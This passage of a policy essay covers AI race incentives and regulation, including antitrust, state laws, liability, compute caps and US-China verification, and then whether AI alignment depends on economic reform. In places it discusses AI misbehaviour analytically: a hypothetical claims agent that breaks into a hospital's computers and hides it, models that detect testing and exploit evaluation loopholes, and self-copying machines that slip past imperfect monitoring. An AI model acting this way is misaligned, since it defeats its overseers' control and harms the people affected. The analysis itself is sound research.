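Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can pause on its own. Anthropic did not need a waiver to delay its next model, nor did OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A second company may slow down in response to the first, as long as the two have not agreed to it. Directors still have duties to shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic have more room to put safety first.

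Holland & Knight notes that developers can also admit outside evaluators without coordinating with competitors. But the evaluators could create a legal problem if they regularly told each developer how fast its rivals were training, because that is the kind of information sharing that worries antitrust agencies. Reporting to a regulator instead would be much safer.

A company may also publish its safety policy and explain when it would pause, but it has to be more careful about making the pause conditional on what rivals do. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, of using a conference call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war. Valassis settled. An executive who announces that the company will train more slowly if three named rivals do the same could face a similar accusation, even if none of them replies.

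This is a problem for pacing because a conditional promise would give rivals the assurance they need in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer can safely announce, under the law, that "we will delay our next model by six weeks", but rivals learn little from this about what the developer will do afterwards. Promising that "we will keep to this pace for as long as you do" would give them a much better reason to slow down, but it also looks much more like an offer to collude.

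Competitors can, however, jointly lobby the government for a law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected such lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the companies hope to gain from it at their rivals' expense. If Congress then set a limit on training, each developer would have to obey it, with or without an agreement among developers.

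## Which public rules weaken the incentive to hurry

A law can bind every developer without any agreement among them, but it won't necessarily slow them down. To weaken the incentive to hurry, it has to reduce what a developer gains by arriving first or make the developer bear more of the harm that hurrying causes. A law that only demands more safety work still lets developers choose how fast to move. In Gan's model, developers respond to safety audits by speeding up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the audits' benefit.

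Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally mandatory. Most of the rules adopted since then require audits or disclosure and don't limit speed.

### What the current rules require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the least legal force. President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

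The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it carries no penalty. It names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

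Three states already have binding laws: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

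Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins.

California took a different approach to auditing in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent evaluation, CIO Dive reports. Under SB 813, a state agency must develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. The bill's text states that it does not require any developer to hire a verifier (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

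The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally have extra duties, including assessing risks, protecting the models against theft and reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirements | Start | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
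| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |
| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
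| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York, plus an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors who seek state approval or registration | Expertise and independence | SB 813 from 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of approval or registration |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU | Documentation; risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

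A June 2026 version of AB 1405, published by CalMatters, also let the state refer auditors who broke the rules to the attorney general.

### How the fines compare with the gain from hurrying

At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, or about $222 million a day. The highest fine in New York or Illinois equals about 20 minutes of that revenue. The highest European fine would be about $2.4 billion, or 11 days' worth.

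Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a legally required risk assessment to launch early. In Illinois, it would still gain at least $497 million even if the state was certain to catch it. In Europe, it would lose money on average if the chance of receiving the full fine was above about 21%. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger threat than the fine because it takes away the sales that the company hurried to win.

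The comparison slightly understates the effect of the state laws, since a company that breaks one also risks its reputation and its relations with regulators. A public finding that a developer had lied about its safety tests could cost it far more than $3 million in lost contracts. But that loss depends on how customers react, and they may not care about a risk that falls mostly on other people.

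### Why audits leave the pace to developers

The state laws let each large developer write its own safety framework, and Illinois can penalise a developer that doesn't follow it. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. For example, if a framework required the developer to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, Illinois could penalise the developer for using it sooner. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that promises very little has little to comply with, so the penalty may discourage the firm commitments that would be most useful to rivals.

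The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate approved, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The law resembles a licensing system in this respect, but the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes no evidence of safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

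The same Act requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This is useful because much of the race happens before release. But the summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, so rivals don't see them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes it harder for developers to hold each other back, and these summaries would not make it easier.

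Audits also depend on the auditor's independence. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A pollution experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this arrangement can distort audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied several hundred industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

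Unlike an auditor measuring smoke, an auditor of frontier models mostly has no clear standard to apply. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The audit laws could still make a stricter rule easier to enforce later, because any limit on risk or speed needs people who can check whether developers are complying, and the audits would train some of them.

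### Making permission depend on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and it extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. In 2026, the AI Futures Project worked out a version for AI in which assessors estimate the risk and the government caps it.

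Suppose the government allows a developer to continue only if its activities carry no more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per month. Developer A has the most capable model, but assessors put its risk at 0.3%. Developer B is two months behind, and assessors put its risk at 0.05%. B may continue, while A must wait until it can show that its risk is within the limit. A's head start now matters much less, and its quickest way to regain the lead is to do more safety work.

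The cap also has to account for the number of developers. If one developer runs a 0.1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe over a year is about 1.2%. With three developers at that limit and independent risks, it is about 3.5%. A government that wants to limit the total risk would have to tighten each company's limit whenever another one reaches the frontier, or set one limit for the industry and decide how to divide it.

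The main weakness is the estimate itself. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to find its failure rate, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. The surveys of AI researchers and the scenario behind Gan's model give figures from 5% to 75%, though they refer to different things. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. If one assessor estimates 0.03% and another 0.3%, the choice of assessor decides whether the developer may continue. A government would therefore do well to assign assessors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

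I think even a fairly inaccurate estimate would provide most of the benefit, as long as its errors did not favour whoever was in the lead. A developer would still gain more from safety work than it does under a disclosure law. A system that produced overly favourable estimates would be worse than none, because it would give official approval to a race.

### When the government could block a model under Anthropic's draft bill

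Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover a developer training very large models only if it had yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

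The government could block a model's release or use only if all of these conditions were met:

- The risk is foreseeable and near-term.
- The model could cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce persuades a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

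The draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety-case rule puts it on the developer. This matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The developer can then continue under the draft, because the government cannot yet show a foreseeable, near-term risk, but under a safety-case rule it has to wait until it can reduce the uncertainty.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. This suggests a court would need evidence of something much worse than the break-ins of 2026, although the government could still use the power because the test concerns future harm. The power also seems too narrow to slow a race in which each step adds a little risk and no single model is obviously about to cause a disaster.

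The draft predates Amodei's essay of 30 November. The waiting period and capability thresholds in that essay would reduce the reward for speed more than anything in Baker Botts' summary of the bill.

### How liability changes a release decision

Liability makes the developer pay for harm to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model now or spend three more months testing it. Waiting would cost it $2 billion in profit and lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Such an accident would do $300 billion of damage to other people, so waiting would save them $3 billion on average.

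| What the developer would pay after an accident | Expected payment if it releases now | Expected payment if it waits | Saving from waiting | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | Release now |
| The full $300 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | Wait |
| $100 billion, which is all it has | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Release now |

With full liability, the developer saves more by waiting than it loses in profit. But if it can pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, it saves only $1 billion by waiting, so it releases the model. It would still release the model if the accident did $3 trillion of damage, although waiting would then save outsiders $30 billion on average. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

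A high market value does not ensure that an AI company could pay damages after a catastrophe. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, but most of that value was expected future profit, which a catastrophe would probably destroy before the victims could collect. Liability also could not be enforced if an AI system caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

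Full liability would also leave developers with some incentive to race. If arriving first were worth $4 billion to the developer instead of $2 billion, it would release now even under full liability. Releasing now could be right if the extra profit came from benefits to customers, but some of it would come from sales taken from a rival, which are no gain to society. In Gan's model too, developers that accounted for all the hazard their research added still moved much faster than they would under a common rule.

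Ordinary lawsuits impose much less than full liability. A victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge what is reasonable by industry practice. If every developer is hurrying, that standard may be low.

Laws and bills differ in how much they protect developers from liability. The Illinois audit law gives victims no new right to sue, but it does not change their existing rights. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, which gives developers a reason to get an audit without guaranteeing them protection. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444 of February 2026, would protect them much more. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or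 recklessly if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. In the example above, a careless but not reckless developer would move from the second row of the table to the first.

### Near misses and compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial answer to the bankruptcy problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger, uninsurable one. The developer would then pay for that risk before any catastrophe, while it still had money.

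In the example, a developer with $100 billion ignores $2 billion of the $3 billion that waiting would save outsiders. Suppose releasing now also brings a 20% chance of a smaller accident that does $1 billion of damage, and waiting would cut that chance to 10%. An extra award of $20 billion after the smaller accident would add $2 billion (10% of $20 billion) to the developer's expected saving from waiting, so the developer would choose to wait.

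A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, the same difficulty that assessors of a safety case face. The award in the example is also 20 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten times the damage or more will rarely be constitutional. A legislature might have to redefine the payment in law, for example as a fine.

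Compulsory insurance could help because the developer would pay for the risk before an accident. If an insurer covered the whole $300 billion and could measure the risk accurately, it would have to charge at least $6 billion for a release now and $3 billion for one after more tests. Insurers would then have good reason to inspect developers' work.

But no insurer is likely to offer that much cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. One possible model is the US scheme for nuclear power, which makes about $16 billion available. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that cover. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but it might also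 make each one less careful, since the others would share the bill. The $16 billion is also small compared with the harms that concern advocates of pacing.

### Taxes and caps on computing power

A tax on computing power would make fast development more expensive for everyone. In the earlier example of two developers, each gains 1 unit by going fast. If going fast requires 4 extra units of spending on computing power, a tax above 25% on that spending makes going carefully the better choice. But if the market doubles from 12 units to 24, the gain from going fast rises to 5 units, and the tax has to exceed 125%. To set the rate, the government would need to know how much developers expect to win, and those expectations can change within months.

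Most taxes of this kind would also fall on the computing power used to serve customers, which doesn't make the race dangerous. A tax on research alone would be better targeted, but it would give developers a reason to report research computing as serving customers. As Pinter's model showed, a charge on the wrong sector can do harm.

Regulators can set a cap without guessing the size of the prize. If no developer may use more than a certain amount of computing power for training, a larger prize doesn't lead to a faster run. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits on quantity tend to work better than taxes when a small excess does great damage, and worse when an overly strict limit is very costly. Caps therefore make more sense for people who expect a sharp threshold of danger, and taxes for people who expect gradual harm and large benefits.

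A fixed cap on computing power constrains developers less as researchers learn to do more with the same hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer under a constant cap could still increase the effective size of its training runs by a factor of 2.8 each year. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce an answer. A cap on initial training would miss much of this improvement. The Illinois definition of a frontier model also counts later training, but not the computing power used to produce answers.

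### Subsidies for safety work

Subsidies for safety research are politically easier, but they don't change the reward for speed. If a company would have spent $1 billion on safety anyway, a $1 billion grant may also free that amount for capability research. To prevent this, a government could pay only for spending above last year's level, although this works badly without agreement on which research counts as safety.

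Funding outside researchers avoids most of this problem. The discussion draft of a federal AI bill released in June 2026 would give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The money would pay for people who can judge developers' claims, but it would slow the race only if someone could act on their findings.

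### Sharing exceptional profits

The reward for arriving first could also be reduced directly. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a substantial part of any profits so large that they would require a fundamental breakthrough in AI. It suggests measuring these profits against world economic output, one per cent of which is now more than $1 trillion a year.

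Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a smaller prize. In the race between three developers, the hazard saving needed to justify a month's delay would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8% if the winner had to give half of the prize to the public. It would fall to about 2.6% if the winner had to divide that half between the two losers instead, because the gap between the winner's and losers' payoffs would be much smaller.

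A rule that compensates the companies that lose the race seems to weaken the incentive to hurry more than one that benefits the public, even though the winner gives up the same amount. But it would be harder to defend, since the public bears the risk and gets nothing. Without a law, an agreement among rivals to pool profits would also risk an antitrust case.

Companies would have to sign the Windfall Clause voluntarily, and the company most determined to win has the least reason to sign. The clause would also take effect only at profits far above what developers earn today, so it would not change the competition for next year's customers. A tax on exceptional profits could bind every company in a country, although a company that expected one might move its profits abroad. Neither the clause nor the tax would affect executives who want to be first for the sake of power or prestige.

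### Whether foreign developers would overtake

Opponents of these rules argue that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In September, Xiaomi said its newest model scored 46.3 on an index of AI capability on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to SiliconANGLE and the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis. The difference in scores is hard to convert into months, but both comparisons put American developers ahead.

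The objection applies much more to caps on training than to rules about sales. A cap binds only companies within the country's reach, while a sales rule can cover any company that sells there, which is why the EU can fine American developers. If the United States required insurance or a safety case for any model sold there, a Chinese company would gain no advantage in the American market by skipping it. The rule would not cover models used only inside China or by its armed forces, and it would be hard to enforce against a model that people can download and run themselves.

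Audit and disclosure laws barely slow AI development, so they give foreign rivals little advantage. The objection that regulation helps foreign rivals is therefore strongest against the rules that would slow the race most.

The United States can also limit the chips that Chinese developers use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, one of its advanced chips, to China. On 16 November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. An administration trying to slow China down would not normally approve that many chips, so the fear of losing the race has not always determined its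 decisions.

### What an agreement with China would have to verify

In September 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios and Reuters. They planned the next exchange by November. A channel like this could help prevent a crisis after an accident, but it doesn't limit development. Each side would want a way to tell whether the other was cheating before it accepted a limit.

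Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. The chips, servers and cooling would need roughly 40 to 50 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide from inspectors, especially if they also have sales records for the chips.

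It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a record of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against it by repeating parts of the calculation. Both countries would also have to track where the chips went. Nvidia has made a small start by requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, as Lau and colleagues report.

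These methods would work best for a cap on the largest training runs. They would be much worse at detecting thousands of smaller experiments, a better algorithm, or training that looks like ordinary use of a model. An agreement could therefore start with what each side can count, such as chips and large data centres, and leave safety cases and research practices to national law. Its limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved, just as a domestic cap would.

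### Where federal law stands after the elections

No federal law limits how fast developers may train or release models, and the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would not either. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from their June draft, which would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that maximum, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, more than a hundred times the highest fine in Illinois but less than two days of Anthropic's revenue.

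Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill, introduced in July, would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. According to Trahan's office, the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

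The elections of 3 November changed who will decide on the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 seats in the Senate. Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These would make the fastest part of the race more visible but would not slow it.

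Other proposals would affect incentives more directly. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules for AI and wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties, but it also aims to preserve American leadership in AI.

Democrats will not be able to pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could then veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments. His Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, 120 days after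 he announced the group.

States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six, and they won full control of six more state governments. A state could copy the Illinois audit law quickly, since the text exists and the same few companies already have to prepare for it. To weaken the incentive to hurry, a state would have to go further, for instance by requiring insurance or expanding liability for harm, and do so before Congress decides how much state law to override.

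## Whether solving one problem requires solving the other

Insurance and liability rules could make care more profitable before anyone has solved AI alignment, and researchers can make a model more honest without changing any law. In that sense the two problems are separate pieces of work. It is harder to say whether success on one depends on success on the other, partly because the statement that AI alignment depends on economic alignment can mean four different things:

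- Economic alignment is necessary, so AI alignment will fail without it.
- It is sufficient, so aligned AI will follow once firms' rewards match what is good for people.
- It must come first, so work on AI alignment is wasted until the economy has changed.
- It helps, so AI alignment is more likely to succeed with it than without it.

Two things can both be necessary even if people work on them at the same time, and something can help a great deal without being necessary. O'Neill and colleagues claim that the economy has to change first, which is a much stronger claim than that changing it would help. Each claim can also be made in reverse, with economic alignment depending on AI alignment.

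### Four combinations of success and failure

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI agent to decide claims. In today's economy, the insurer earns more when it pays out less. In a reformed economy, its policyholders own it and want it to pay every valid claim. "Aligned" here means directly aligned, so the agent does what the insurer wants.

| Case | What goes wrong | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, today's economy | The agent finds lawful reasons to refuse claims from people who are unlikely to appeal | Sick policyholders |
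| Misaligned AI, reformed economy | The agent closes claims without reading them, and breaks into a hospital's computers to get records faster | Policyholders, the hospital and its patients |
| Both solved | Members vote not to cover an expensive treatment | The few patients who need it |
| Neither solved | The agent refuses claims as asked, and also breaks into the hospital and hides this from the insurer | Policyholders, the hospital, its patients and the insurer's owners |

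Aligned AI in today's economy is working as intended, so better technical work would not help the policyholders. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed dangers of this kind, which at their worst include a concentrated economy and broken democratic institutions. Gradual disempowerment, described by Kulveit and colleagues, is another such danger.

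A misaligned agent in a reformed economy harms people even though nobody gains from it. If the agent were far more capable and resisted correction, everyone could suffer, including its owners. When both problems are solved, people still disagree and make mistakes, but they can vote again or correct the agent.

When neither problem is solved, one failure can partly offset the other, because an AI agent that ignores instructions is less useful for a bad purpose. Solving only direct alignment, so that AI follows instructions, could therefore leave some people worse off, even though it would lower the risk that everyone loses control of AI.

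A socially aligned agent, by contrast, would refuse to cheat the policyholders, even in today's economy. But the insurer could then buy a more obedient agent from another developer, and developers who want its business have a reason to sell one. So although companies can profit from direct alignment without economic reform, something must make them build and buy socially aligned agents. A law could do this for AI alone, without changing the goals of the whole economy.

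### Races without profit

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that removing the profit motive would not be enough to end the AI race. The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, out of fear that Germany would build one first. DuPont, which built the project's plutonium reactors, agreed to a profit of one dollar. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

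The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it still hurried to catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons. Between 1949 and 1956, its plutonium plant at Mayak dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their water.

In the earlier example of two developers, going fast gains a developer 4 units and adds 3 to expected losses. If 3 of the 4 units are profit and 1 is national security, removing the profit makes it better to be careful. But if security alone is worth more than 3 units to each developer, they will keep racing even without profit.

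Defenders of changing the economy first can point out that neither wartime America nor Stalin's Soviet Union had an economy devoted to human wellbeing. These cases therefore show only that abolishing profit is not enough to stop a country from hurrying, and not how a reformed economy would behave. But a reformed country would still have rivals that could make it hurry.

Removing profit would probably still slow AI development, because private investors supply much of the money and governments would have to replace it through taxes or borrowing. This supports the claim that aligning the economic system helps with AI alignment.

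### Why a well-meaning owner can still build a misaligned system

Economic alignment gives firms a reason to build AI that is good for people, but they still have to work out how. One difficulty is describing what people want completely enough for a system to pursue it. As Pinter notes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy for what people want makes them worse off.

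Suppose a publicly owned hospital has 90 staff hours a day to divide between speed, accuracy and patients' comfort. Patients value each at the square root of the hours spent on it. At first the hospital spends 25 hours on each and wastes 15, so the total benefit is 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. The managers then tell an AI scheduler to maximise speed and accuracy, which they can measure, and forget to mention comfort.

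| Stage | Hours for speed, accuracy and comfort | Measured score | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25, 25, 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Scheduler uses the wasted hours | 32.5, 32.5, 25 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Scheduler takes hours from comfort | 45, 45, 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The score rises throughout, but patients end up worse off than at the start. The hospital has no shareholders, and its managers meant well. They could add comfort to the goal, but they might forget something else.

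A scheduler told to stop after a modest improvement would have done good, but any owner, for-profit or not, could give that instruction. Commercial pressure has more effect on whether the managers test the scheduler long enough to notice the problem, so economic alignment is again helpful but not sufficient.

### Whether aligned AI would survive natural selection

Even if developers solve alignment once, the solution may not last. If AI systems help to make other AI systems, those that spread fastest may come to dominate, whether or not people benefit. Pinter's price discipline assumes that the agents' aims stay fixed. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let the aims change. (They revised the paper in December 2025; the results here are from the January 2024 version.)

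In the model, each firm runs a machine on electricity. The machine's software divides its output between consumer goods and new machines, and copies itself onto every new machine. Each machine lasts one round, so the software that is best for people has each machine make exactly one replacement and put the rest of its output into goods. Firms cannot change the software, but they decide how much electricity to supply, so they can always unplug a machine.

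Now suppose that a copying error creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy of themselves. What happens next depends on what the buyers of machines can see:

- If buyers know exactly what the software does, market prices can keep the economy efficient. Machines that copy themselves too much can sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to power them to make more.
- If buyers can see nothing, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The ones that make more copies take over.
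- If buyers see the number of copies plus a random error, the machines that make more copies still take over, however small the error is.

Unless buyers can see the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines, and people have nothing to consume.

Small deviations succeed because they are hard to detect. Suppose the measurement error is never more than 0.1, and small errors are more common than large ones. Honest machines then score between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies scores above 1.1 about 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap its copies whenever that happens, its descendants die out. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies scores above 1.1 only about 0.5% of the time, so its descendants increase by about 0.5% a round under the same rule.

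The theorem gives the final outcome but not how long it takes to reach. In this example, the machines that make 1.01 copies double in number about every 140 rounds. If monitoring were ten times as precise, even the fastest-spreading deviation would need about 14,000 rounds to double. Better monitoring could therefore delay the outcome for a long time.

A regulator could also be stricter than the market and scrap every machine that scored above 1.05. This would destroy one in eight honest machines, but the machines that make 1.01 copies would then become less common relative to the honest ones. Buyers would not scrap these machines on their own, because they expect a machine with such a score to be honest.

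The final outcome is also hard to take literally, because firms would keep running machines that make nothing for people only if machines and electricity were free and no government intervened. The more useful lesson is that the takeover depends on what buyers can observe. A publicly owned buyer with the same imperfect scores would make the same mistakes, so changing who owns the firms would not by itself prevent the takeover.

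*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) also finds that monitoring has to improve in more than one way. In its simulations, no single measure kept deceptive traits from taking over a population of models without greatly reducing performance. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models kept those traits from taking over without such a large loss in performance.

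*The Selfish Machine* objects that people select AI systems with foresight, much as breeders select tame animals, and can choose traits such as obedience. If so, even a ruthless market might not favour selfish AI. Companies today do seem to choose models with this kind of foresight. But the paper accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

### Whether AI agents could keep one another aligned

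In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers the more dangerous situation, in which people no longer control AI agents directly. The agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in winning new farms, which inherit its written principles, or constitution.

An agent that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as a selfish one, so sharing dies out unless something protects it. Agents could protect it by trading only with those that share. In Chassang's mathematical model this eventually fails, because an agent that shares but trades with everyone does at least as well as one that trades only with sharers. Once enough agents trade with everyone, selfish ones can spread. Under a stricter norm, agents reject anyone who does not apply the same rules. If agents share half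 their beer, this norm defeats selfish agents as long as more than two-thirds of the population follows it.

But the agents' principles keep changing at random, and eventually enough of them change together to break that majority. Restoring the norm is much harder, because its few followers give away beer and refuse most trades. When such changes are rare, a population of ten would follow the norm only about 0.2% of the time, according to Chassang's formula.

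A pragmatic version lasts longer. Its followers behave like selfish agents when they are in the minority, and they start sharing and rejecting outsiders only when they are a large enough majority. When changes are rare and the only rivals are selfish, the population follows this version at least half the time.

Chassang also simulated the game with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making the agents' decisions. There were 100 farms, 100 rounds and ten runs for each set of starting principles:

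| Starting principles | Beer given to people | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also reject partners who don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also reject partners who don't apply similar rules | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The pragmatic agents gave people the most, but they too shared less over time. Sharing by agents with the other three sets of principles fell to about 6% of the beer in the last 20 rounds. The ranking was similar with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

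The simulation makes drift fairly easy. Each round, 40 farms are replaced, the model has a 25% chance of rewriting one of each farm's principles from scratch, and the agents revise their principles to improve their results. But agents can also read their partners' principles, which would be difficult with real companies' systems. Chassang adds that the method cannot work if production becomes highly concentrated, because a dominant producer does not need anyone's permission to trade.

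Chassang thinks the same reasoning applies to firms and governments, and that a principle may last longer if its followers relax it when they would otherwise disappear. OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards partly follows this logic, but it includes no penalty like the pragmatic agents' refusal to trade with those that break the norm.

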